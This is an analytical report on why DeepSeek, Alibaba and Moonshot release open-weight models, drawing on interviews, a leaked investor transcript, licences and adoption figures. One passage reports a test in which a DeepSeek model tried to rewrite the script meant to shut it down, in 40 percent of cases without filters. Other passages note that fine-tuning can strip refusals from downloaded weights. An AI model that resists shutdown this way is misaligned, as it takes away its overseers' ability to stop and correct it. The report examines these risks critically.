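# How Chinese developers justify open-weight releases of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models

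## What did DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release, and what does open-weight mean?

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. All three publish many of their models on the internet, where anyone can copy, run and change them. Their main American competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their strongest models on their own computers and sell access. The Chinese companies have defended publishing their models for reasons that include open science, a larger community of developers, lower prices and China's standing in technology. But publishing a model also makes it available to people who may misuse it, and the developer cannot take it back.

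### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text as tokens (short pieces, often a word or part of one) and computes which token is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the predictions are good. Training is the expensive part. Anyone who has the finished weights and the much shorter program that combines them has the working model.

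Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, with no account, no fee per token and no developer watching the traffic. That matters to a hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside server. The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to change its style, its knowledge or what it refuses to do. They can also distill it, which means training a second model on its outputs. DeepSeek (2025) invited this when it released its R1 model ("Distill & commercialize freely!") and published six smaller models made by distilling R1.

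Users need their own hardware to run the weights. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and a model of that size needs a server full of data-centre chips. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 2026 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, which are small enough for an ordinary laptop. The weights are unlabelled numbers, so a downloader cannot tell from them what text the model learned from or why it gives a particular answer.

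An open-weight release also leaves out some safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can screen requests and answers with separate filters on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explained that these filters don't come with the weights. The released model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, though fine-tuning can weaken them.

### Why release is permanent

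A developer can delete a model's files from its own page, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, and any of those people can post them again. For example, in September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send all requests for it to a newer model, V4.1-Flash. This ended access to V4-Pro for customers of DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who had downloaded the model could keep running it for as long as they liked.

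The owner of a hosted model can fix a dangerous flaw overnight for every user, but when a developer publishes corrected weights, the old ones remain available. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, recommends the October version but still lists the original. Users who prefer the older behaviour, for good reasons or bad, can keep using the original.

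### Open-weight and open source

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, extended it to AI in 2024. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and code and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

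By that test, the three companies' main releases are open-weight but not open source. DeepSeek has described its training data in general terms, as web pages, e-books and material licensed from other firms, but has not published it. In the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of zero on whether it discloses how it acquired the data. Alibaba disclosed neither the training data nor the training methods when it launched Qwen3.8-Max, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Moonshot released more than most with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report and parts of the company's infrastructure code alongside the weights. A well-funded laboratory could learn a good deal from these materials but could not use them to retrain K3.

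The releases also differ in their licences. Many use MIT or Apache 2.0, standard software licences that permit almost any use, including commercial use. Others use terms that the company wrote itself. Moonshot's terms for K3, for example, require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement.

In practice, people use these terms loosely. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, says that "open source", applied to AI models, mainly means open weights. DeepSeek called R1 "fully open-source". Willison noted with approval that Moonshot consistently describes K3 as "open weight".

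### The three companies

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng, one of the fund's founders, set up DeepSeek in 2023, and the fund paid for its early research and its chips. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), which the company rated as equal to OpenAI's o1. Its largest release came on 24 April 2026, when DeepSeek (2026) published a preview of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash, which replaced V4-Pro, followed in September. It has 552 billion parameters, about a third of V4-Pro's size, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

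Alibaba is much older and larger than the other two. It began in Hangzhou in 1999 as an online trading business, runs the Taobao and Tmall marketplaces, and owns Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power. Its Qwen team has published models in many sizes since 2023. For most of that time, Alibaba reserved its top "Max" models for paying customers. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) reported that Qwen3.8-Max became the first downloadable Max model when Alibaba released its weights in August 2026. The next flagship, Qwen4-Max, appeared on 16 November. According to *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026), Alibaba offers it only through its API, which gives customers paid access to the model on Alibaba's own computers. The first downloadable Qwen4 model, dated 4 December, is far smaller.

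The machine-learning researcher Yang Zhilin and colleagues founded Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, in 2023. Venture capital firms and large technology companies have funded it, including its rival Alibaba. Its chatbot and its models are both called Kimi. Moonshot became known abroad with K2 in July 2025 and published the weights of K3 a year later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its latest model, K3.1 Pro, as K3 with a much longer final stage of training. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed.

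### The releases

The table gives both total and active parameters because nearly all the recent models are mixtures of experts. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 896 experts that uses 16 for each token. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines how much computation each token requires. B stands for billion and T for trillion. Where a generation came in several sizes, the row shows the largest.

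| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236B | 21B | DeepSeek's own |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B | 37B | DeepSeek's own |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671B | 37B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 685B | 37B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552B | 6 of 384 experts, plus a shared one | MIT |
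| Qwen, first generation | from August 2023 | 72B | all | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen2 | June 2024 | 72B | all | Alibaba's own; Apache 2.0 for smaller sizes |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 72B | all | Alibaba's own; Apache 2.0 for most smaller sizes |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 235B | 22B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | 397B | 17B | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4T | 95B | Alibaba's own |
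| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35B | about 3.8B | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T | 32B | modified MIT |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1T | 32B | modified MIT |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | Moonshot's own |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8T | about 104B | Moonshot's own |

The size of the largest model on the list grew about twelvefold between May 2024 and July 2026. The gap with the best closed models also narrowed, at least on general tests. K3 ranked third overall with the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it came out, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). So the companies are giving away models close to their best, and K3 was also close to the best that anyone was selling at the time.

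### How many people use them

Most of the adoption figures come through Chinese state media, but several bodies compiled them. Hugging Face, the New York company that runs the main website for sharing models, counts downloads and user-made variants. In July 2026 Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited Hugging Face data in reporting that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. In March Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. One such variant is Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which the government-backed programme AI Singapore built on Qwen for Southeast Asian languages.

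China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gives a larger figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. People's Daily reported it in late November without a breakdown by company. The newspaper had reported the same figure in July, so it is probably a threshold the models had passed by then rather than a current count.

None of these numbers measures how many people use the models. Hugging Face records a download whenever a machine requests certain files from a model. A company whose test system fetches a fresh copy every night adds hundreds of downloads a year but perhaps no users, while a hosting firm may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Copies passed from one machine to another aren't counted. Downloads also favor small models, because far more people can try a model that fits on a laptop than one that fills a server. A 41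 percent share of downloads is therefore weak evidence of who is running V4-Pro or K3.

Figures from OpenRouter come closer to measuring use. This American service gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single account, and it publishes the number of tokens each model processes. People's Daily reported that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November 2026 and held first place for the 29th week running. In early August, the most popular single model was DeepSeek's V4-Flash, with 7.22 trillion tokens in a week, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026).

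Even so, OpenRouter gives a limited view of use. People's Daily put China's own consumption at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, while OpenRouter's weekly figure for Chinese models works out at about 17 trillion a day. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, many of whom care about price, and its figures exclude models run on private servers. When K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already offering the model on OpenRouter. The totals count tokens bought from Moonshot itself together with tokens bought from independent hosts, although only the independent hosts depend on Moonshot having published the weights. The figures are good enough to show that developers use Chinese models heavily, but they don't separate use that depends on open weights from use that depends on low prices.

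### The standard for judging a release

Heavy use of a model spreads both its benefits and its possible harms. The harm is usually measured as marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A net-benefit justification is a published argument that the benefits of a release outweigh its marginal risk, and it has to estimate both. General praise for openness does not meet this standard. Proof that a model can do harm is also insufficient if an equally capable model was already free to download, because it does not show that the release added risk.

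DeepSeek adopted part of this reasoning in a new policy in December 2026. Before deciding whether to publish a new model's weights, the company will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model already available, separately for each type of danger, according to TechNode's summary, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). All the DeepSeek models in the table came out before that policy.

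## Why does DeepSeek say it publishes its models?

DeepSeek's reasons come mainly from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who rarely speaks in public. He explained them in an interview in July 2024, when few people outside China had heard of the company, and more fully in a private meeting with investors, a transcript of which leaked two years after the interview. Liang's opinions matter because he has kept control of DeepSeek. Most of the outsiders who bought into the company in 2026 have no votes and can't sell for five years, the journalist 黄 (2026) reported in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article on DeepSeek's plans to go public.

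When Liang says "open source", he uses the term in its loose sense, for publishing weights, papers and some code.

### The 2024 interview

Liang gave the interview to Lily Yu, a reporter for an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. DeepSeek-V2 had just set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. V2 was cheap to run partly because of a new design, multi-head latent attention, which cut memory use to 5 to 13 percent of what the common design needs. DeepSeek had published the details, and Yu asked what would protect the company's business once everyone copied them.

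Liang argued, in an answer that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives in English, that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast. OpenAI kept its methods secret, and others were catching up anyway. If no invention stays exclusive for long, a company's lasting advantage is its ability to keep inventing. Liang located that ability in DeepSeek's staff, who learn on the job and get used to inventing things together. Publishing a design lets competitors copy it but does not give them that team.

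Liang then argued that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing papers and models, and that it benefits from doing so. He said researchers take pride in seeing other people build on their work, and that contributing to open source earns a company respect, which makes it attractive to work for. He concluded that open source is "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". When Yu pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and then closed their models, Liang replied that DeepSeek would not do the same because having a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

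The claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing is the weakest step in the argument. It follows only if a temporary lead is worth nothing, and elsewhere in the interview Liang said that technology has no secrets but that copying it takes time and money. A company that publishes its design saves its rivals some of both. DeepSeek could ignore that loss in 2024 because High-Flyer funded it, Liang had no short-term plans to raise money, and he said that selling cloud services was not the main goal. The main goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. In May 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, by the same reporter (于, 2023), had already described a laboratory that wanted to investigate general intelligence as well as replicate ChatGPT.

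The argument about pride and recruitment is more plausible, though most of the evidence is Liang's word. ChinaTalk's translation does give one example of someone following DeepSeek's work in the way he meant. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, admired the V2 paper and used its training setup for his own models. An engineer at a closed laboratory would not normally get that kind of recognition. But when Yu asked how such an obscure company could attract the best researchers, Liang said they come for the hardest problems and didn't mention openness in that answer.

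### The leaked transcript

In late July 2026, a Chinese PDF began to circulate online that appears to record a four-hour video meeting between Liang and investors, held on 20 May according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. The text looks like raw speech-recognition output, with unfinished sentences and garbled names. Whoever published it added a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg could not verify it either, and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer the agency's questions.

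There are good reasons to think the substance of the leaked comments is genuine. Five weeks before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. Bloomberg had also reported that Liang promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models. After the leak, Fan and Li learned from people familiar with the matter that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors.

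The exact wording is less reliable, especially in English. One translation gives a figure for the funding round that is ten times too large. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter that printed the Chinese and English side by side, has the correct figure of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). In the Chinese transcript, Liang talks about spending "五百亿" (50 billion).

The version Wu published in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* contains a more serious error about openness. In it, Liang calls restraint a strategy and adds that "not open-sourcing is the same". Wu suspected a transcription mistake because Liang defends open-sourcing everywhere else. The Chinese PDF supports this suspicion, as the phrase there is "开源这个事" ("this matter of open source"), with no negative.

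Some transcription errors have misled careful readers. One investor asked about catching up with something the software rendered as "MILES", "MIS" and "Office". Momentum Works, a Singapore research firm that translated part of the meeting, took the first two to be the name of an internal DeepSeek training tool. But the investor was asking what level of performance DeepSeek could reach, so these are more likely misheard names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus.

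The setting also affects how far to trust Liang's remarks. The host asked the investors not to record the meeting or pass on sensitive details, so he probably wasn't tailoring his remarks to the public. But he was speaking to people about to invest in the company, which gave him a strong incentive to reassure them that giving models away would not ruin it.

### What Liang told the investors

In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and that he couldn't organise people without that vision. He says the company's first few dozen employees would never have joined to get rich. He contrasts DeepSeek with a competitor that also publishes its models but seems to do so under pressure. The competitor's name is blanked out in the Chinese text.

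This is the talent argument of 2024, but Liang now gives it more weight. He describes a stable team as DeepSeek's only core interest, on which he cannot compromise. He believes that giving things away makes employees proud and keeps them together, and that a team that stays together will eventually build AGI. But he also says the funding round greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, because employees received valuable share options. That makes it hard to tell how much of their loyalty comes from openness.

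The business argument is mostly new. In 2024 Liang played down commercial motives, but in 2026 he told the investors that openness would help DeepSeek succeed commercially. He reasoned that AI might one day account for a tenth of the world economy, which is far too much for one company to keep. A company that tried to keep it all would meet resistance and lose to a rival that was content with less. Liang called the alternative "restraint". *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) described this quality as unusual in a technology founder. However, the argument doesn't fully justify publishing weights, because a company could show the same restraint by keeping its weights private and charging very little.

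Liang said he could see no clear benefit in keeping models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept its models closed and in his view gained nothing from it. He said publishing a model does not let competitors run it as cheaply as DeepSeek does, because they may understand every principle and still lack the will or the organisation to do the engineering. He thought small firms didn't have the people for it and large ones had trouble coordinating them, while DeepSeek was about the right size. But he said DeepSeek must keep its profit margins moderate, since very high ones would leave room for others to undercut it.

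For the same reason, he welcomed rivals that wanted to deploy DeepSeek's models. He said he was willing to help Alibaba, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, and that his only worry was that others would set the models up badly and get poor results or high costs. In the 2024 interview, he had only accepted that others would copy, not offered to help them.

Liang was less consistent about what DeepSeek gives up by publishing its models. He described publishing as ceding profit to others ("让利"), but later said that DeepSeek had lost nothing by it. Wu objects that no one can know how much DeepSeek would have earned had it kept its models closed. Liang's own estimates also suggest that leads can last. He gave inconsistent figures, from six months to two years, for how far DeepSeek was behind the Americans, whose leading companies keep their best models closed. He blamed the gap on a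 shortage of chips. If he is right, secrecy contributes little to the American lead, and DeepSeek gives away less by publishing than it seems to.

His point about running costs does not apply to misuse. A company competing with DeepSeek has to match its cost on billions of tokens, but someone who wants help with a fraud or a cyberattack may need only a few thousand answers. That person can rent a server without caring whether each answer costs twice as much.

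### Is the public model the same one DeepSeek serves?

When an investor asked whether DeepSeek keeps a better version of its models for its own service than the one it publishes, Liang said the two are the same. He said this further proved that openness and business don't conflict, since DeepSeek had published its models throughout 2025 without losing its chatbot's users.

In its latest update, on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek moved its website, app and API to a new version of V4.1-Flash, according to *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026), a magazine article on the company's fundraising. That version is also available for download.

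However, people who download the weights do not get the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, so they have less protection. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model with and without such filters. ChinaTechNews reported that the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of cases without filters and 12 percent with them. Liang's assurance about quality still seems to hold, since the downloaded model is equally capable.

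### How much of the science is open?

DeepSeek can reasonably claim to be open about its methods, because its papers explain its main inventions in enough detail for outsiders to use them, as Carr did. It stayed open after taking outside money. 孔 found that DeepSeek's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open-source releases and technical reports since news of the fundraising broke in April 2026.

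DeepSeek has also published software that it could easily have kept. On 20 October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its models for its own customers at scale, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). In May Liang had told the investors that others would find DeepSeek's low running costs hard to copy, but the release gave competitors some of the means to do so. This suggests he was sincere when he said he wanted rivals to succeed in running the models. It also weakens his commercial case a little, although a rival still needs the chips and engineers to make good use of the software.

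DeepSeek publishes its model designs and finished weights but not its training data. In the transcript, Liang estimates that data makes up nearly half of a model. In Momentum Works' translation, he says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, meaning that they wrote or marked examples for models to learn from, and that at this stage "solving the AI problem comes down to labelling data".

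This limits what other scientists can do with the weights. They cannot repeat the training to check the company's account of it. They also cannot search the data for questions used in public tests, which would show whether a high score reflects ability or memorization. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wants others to be able to reproduce its work, and that he would explain how to anyone who got stuck. When one investor asked how many partners could reproduce the models well, Liang talked about the supply of trained engineers and gave no number.

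The open-science argument therefore supports publishing papers and code more clearly than publishing weights. V2's memory-saving design would have spread through the paper alone. Weights do help researchers who study how models behave, particularly those who could never afford to train one, but Liang did not make that argument in either the interview or the transcript.

### What DeepSeek says about danger

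ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked transcript, observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. The Chinese text confirms this. The risks Liang talks about are business risks, the biggest being that his staff might leave.

The omission is striking because he told the investors that a model could eventually do everything a person can and develop its own successor. He said this would become possible once AI could keep learning after its training ends, as a new employee does in the first months of a job, which it still cannot do. He expected the change to be gradual, and presented it as a convenience that would spare his engineers much tedious work. Many AI safety researchers regard the same development as the point at which people could lose control of AI. Such a model would also be hard to publish, since it could keep improving after anyone downloaded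 it.

DeepSeek didn't discuss safety at the investor meeting, but that doesn't prove it ignores the subject, since companies don't normally set out their safety thinking at such meetings and none of the investors asked. But the 2024 interview also leaves out safety, and ChinaTalk's introduction to it noted that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned only curiosity about AGI, not safety or the stakes for humanity. A DeepSeek engineer, Gao Xi, gave a similar impression in November 2026 when explaining the release of DeepInfer. In remarks quoted by Yicai Global, Gao said the opponent in AI competition is "the passing time" and not other developers. On that view, a release is good because it brings AGI closer, which is a benefit only if AGI arrives safely.

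A month later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, which opens with the company's reasons for releasing weights. Unlike the transcript, this is an official statement. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek argued that open distribution speeds up academic research, drives economic innovation and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Of all the reasons that Liang and the company have given, only the one about outside inspection presents openness as a help to safety. This argument has some merit, because outside testers who have the weights can examine the model without DeepSeek's permission or filters. But people who want to remove the model's refusals have the same access.

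The company also decided to require separate approvals for putting a model online and publishing its weights. DeepSeek could therefore approve a model for its own website but refuse to release the weights, in which case its published model would no longer be the one it serves. In 2024 Liang had promised that DeepSeek would not turn to closed source. By May 2026 he was saying only that its strongest models would probably be open too, according to Chinese press reports cited in Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026).

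## Why does Alibaba say it publishes Qwen?

Alibaba explains its releases in more openly commercial terms than DeepSeek does. Its executives say that free models bring business to Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computers for training and running AI. The engineers who build Qwen have given other reasons, such as helping students and people whose languages most models handle badly.

### From free models to cloud customers

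Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, made the commercial case for open models at a summit in Dubai in February 2026. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), he said that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from something they give away, while "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own data centres and sell applications, can earn money from those instead. Tsai said Alibaba was already doing so, because people train and run their models on its infrastructure.

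Eddie Wu, who heads both the group and its cloud business, had given a longer version in a September 2025 speech, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates in full. Wu predicted that large models would replace today's operating systems. People would create software by describing what they want, and the number of potential developers would grow from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. He wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of that era. Wu expected only five or six cloud companies in the world to be able to supply the enormous computing power all this software would need, and Alibaba plans to be one of them.

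In Alibaba's May 2025 *BABA Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Wu described how a customer comes to rent chips from Alibaba. A manufacturer that has always used its own server room decides to adopt AI and moves some work to the cloud. For simple tasks, it pays for a model through an API. When it wants a model that knows its own data and procedures, it often takes an open model and trains it further. The training requires chips, which the manufacturer can rent from Alibaba directly or through Bailian, Alibaba's platform for customising models.

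This is a good commercial reason to publish weights rather than just charge low prices, because a customer can change a model much more freely with the weights than with only an API. But it doesn't explain why the customer would choose Alibaba's cloud over another. The comparison with Android is weak on this point. Google gives Android away but licenses its app store to phone makers on its own terms, which keeps Google's services in front of users. The Apache 2.0 licence on many Qwen models has no such condition, and a company can run them on Amazon's servers without paying Alibaba anything.

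Tsai talks more about access when he addresses general audiences. In February 2025 he argued that open models make AI available to more people (Salmon, 2025, *Alibaba chair Joe Tsai advocates for open-source AI future*). He later told a CNBC forum in Singapore that free models let anyone build applications, including ones nobody has imagined yet (summarized in Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI*). This is compatible with the cloud argument, since more applications would mean more demand for computing.

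### Which steps have figures behind them

Alibaba argues that free models attract developers, who then build applications that run on computing rented from Alibaba. It has published many figures on developers' adoption of its models and on its total cloud sales, but few that show how much this adoption adds to those sales.

| Date | Qwen downloads | User-made variants | Latest reported annual growth in cloud revenue |
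|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 300 million | over 100,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 | 26% |
| February 2026 | over 1 billion | over 200,000 | 34% |
| August 2026 | over 3 billion in six months | over 300,000 | 45% |

The download and variant counts come from Alibaba's own statements, the last of which Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The growth rates come from Alibaba's quarterly results.

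The first step is well supported. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, but Hugging Face's own data also put Qwen far ahead of Google's models, which had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's, which had 227 million. Hugging Face called Qwen "part of the default workflow" in its report, referring to developers choosing a model to fine-tune. The variants are better evidence than the downloads because somebody had to make each one, though a variant may be just a compressed copy.

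For the second step, Alibaba gives examples but no totals. On the May 2025 call, Wu mentioned livestock farms and manufacturers that were starting to use AI, but didn't say how many used open Qwen models. The number of variants is a poor substitute for a count of applications, since many variants never become products and one model can support hundreds of products.

The third step matters most to Alibaba and has the least direct evidence. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that cloud revenue rose 53 percent to 61 billion yuan (about $9.1 billion) in the September quarter of 2026. AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan of that, or 29 percent. But Alibaba attributed the growth partly to AI laboratories training and running models, and a laboratory training its own model would need to rent chips even if Qwen weren't free. Alibaba also earns cloud revenue by selling access to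 models, including ones it hasn't published. It called this business a new engine of cloud growth in a results statement quoted by 24/7 Wall St. None of these figures measures how many customers came to Alibaba Cloud because they had first downloaded Qwen. Fortune's *Alibaba Group Holding* accurately describes this link as something Alibaba hopes for.

The argument is more convincing in China than abroad. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that the company had 38.1 percent of China's AI cloud market in 2025. If Qwen brings new Chinese customers to the cloud and they choose providers in proportion to current market share, Alibaba gets more than a third of the business without tying the model to its own service. It has no comparable position in the United States or Europe, where most of the new business would probably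 go to its competitors.

It is also hard to tell how much publishing Qwen costs Alibaba. The division that develops the models also runs the Qwen chatbot. It lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, more than the 8.8 billion the cloud division earned. Alibaba blamed the increase in the loss partly on the cost of running the chatbot, which it would have to pay even if it published no models.

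### Why Alibaba publishes so many sizes

By August 2026 Alibaba had published more than 460 models. They range from ones small enough to run on a phone to Qwen3.8-Max, and include models for images, speech and code. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described this approach as open-sourcing every size and every type of data, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

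An analyst asked Wu on the May 2025 call how the small models could help the cloud business, since many of them never run there. Wu agreed that models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, which run on phones and in toys, add little to cloud demand directly. But he said the companies that make those devices often need cloud computing too, because a small model can't do everything the product requires. A toy might answer simple questions itself and send harder ones to a larger model. Wu said that an ordinary graphics card can run models of 32 billion parameters or more, but that companies get better performance and lower costs in the cloud.

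A range of sizes therefore serves developers who couldn't use a single flagship model. A phone maker can't use a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and a student can't afford to train one. Each can start with a small Qwen model and move to a larger one later without learning how a different model family behaves or which tools it needs. Developers also use the sizes together, testing an idea cheaply on a small model before paying to train a large one, or using a large model to help train a small one.

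### What AI Singapore did with Qwen

Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, which AI Singapore released in late 2025, shows how much training an adopter can save. AI Singapore started with Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. It then trained the model on about 100 billion more tokens from its own collection of text in seven languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Finally, it used about 8 million question-and-answer pairs to teach the model to follow instructions, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025).

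Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, a figure that People's Daily wrongly gave for SEA-LION's own training. AI Singapore's additional training used about one 360th as much text. This made the project affordable for a national programme, which has S$70 million to spend on two model families according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025).

The finished model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). It can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, and anyone can download it for free. These features benefit people whose languages commercial developers tend to neglect.

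Alibaba gained mostly publicity when AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION v4 on Qwen. Alibaba had supplied technical help as well as the model, and the press treated the result as a win over an American rival, as in TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). But AI Singapore did not commit to Alibaba. It also built a version on Google's open Gemma 3 model, and GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that AI Singapore has built variants on four model families, including Meta's Llama.

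The Gemma version is a better example of the cloud argument than the Qwen version. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* says that AI Singapore trained it on Google Cloud with help from Google's engineers, so an open model led to use of its developer's cloud. Alibaba's announcement of the Qwen version mentions no cloud contract, and a model that runs on a laptop doesn't create much demand for cloud services.

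However, AI Singapore returned to Qwen for a successor released in May 2026. It based the model on Qwen3.6-27B and improved it by distilling the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. It could combine the two because Alibaba had published both, which also illustrates why the range of sizes is useful.

The successor's documentation, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, states that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that its developers haven't tested it against hostile prompts. It tells users to add their own safety training. Alibaba counts variants as a sign of success, but each one depends on someone other than Alibaba to check that it is safe. A national programme with dozens of staff left that check to its users, and many of the people behind the other 300,000 variants have fewer resources.

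### The researchers' reasons

Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, gave a less strategic explanation in a talk in Beijing in January 2026. He says in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* that people often ask why the team publishes its models, and that much of it came about by chance.

The small models are his best example. In 2023 the team had a 1.8-billion-parameter model that it used only for cheap internal experiments. A junior colleague suggested publishing it. Lin thought the model was almost useless, but the colleague explained that many master's and doctoral students couldn't afford to experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and that a smaller one would help them graduate on time. Phone makers later told the team that 7 billion parameters was too big for them and 1.8 billion too small, so it made models in between. Wu explained how small models support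 cloud sales about two years after the first small model, so the explanation is probably a justification for something the team was already doing.

Lin told a similar story about languages. The team had thought Chinese and English would be enough until Korean developers told him Qwen didn't understand any Korean. Friends in Pakistan asked for Urdu because they had no large model they could use. He said the team had yet to cover African languages, for which data is hard to collect. He also said that a developer that isn't trying to help all of humanity might do better not to start.

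Lin also said that outside users find faults, a practical benefit that Alibaba's executives rarely mention. When one of the team's image models removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly, which ruins the result for anyone who needs to line up the two versions. Lin said the team would never have noticed without the open-source community, and the team made fixing it a priority for the next version. Users of a closed model can also report faults, but they can't look for the cause or test a fix themselves.

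Lin's reasons and the company's don't conflict as long as openness also helps sell cloud services. He acknowledged the connection, saying that much of the team's work was closely related to Alibaba Cloud's customers and that the team already used most of its computing power to deliver what was required of it. The two goals diverge when a student uses Qwen but never becomes a customer, which Lin would count as a success and the company as a cost.

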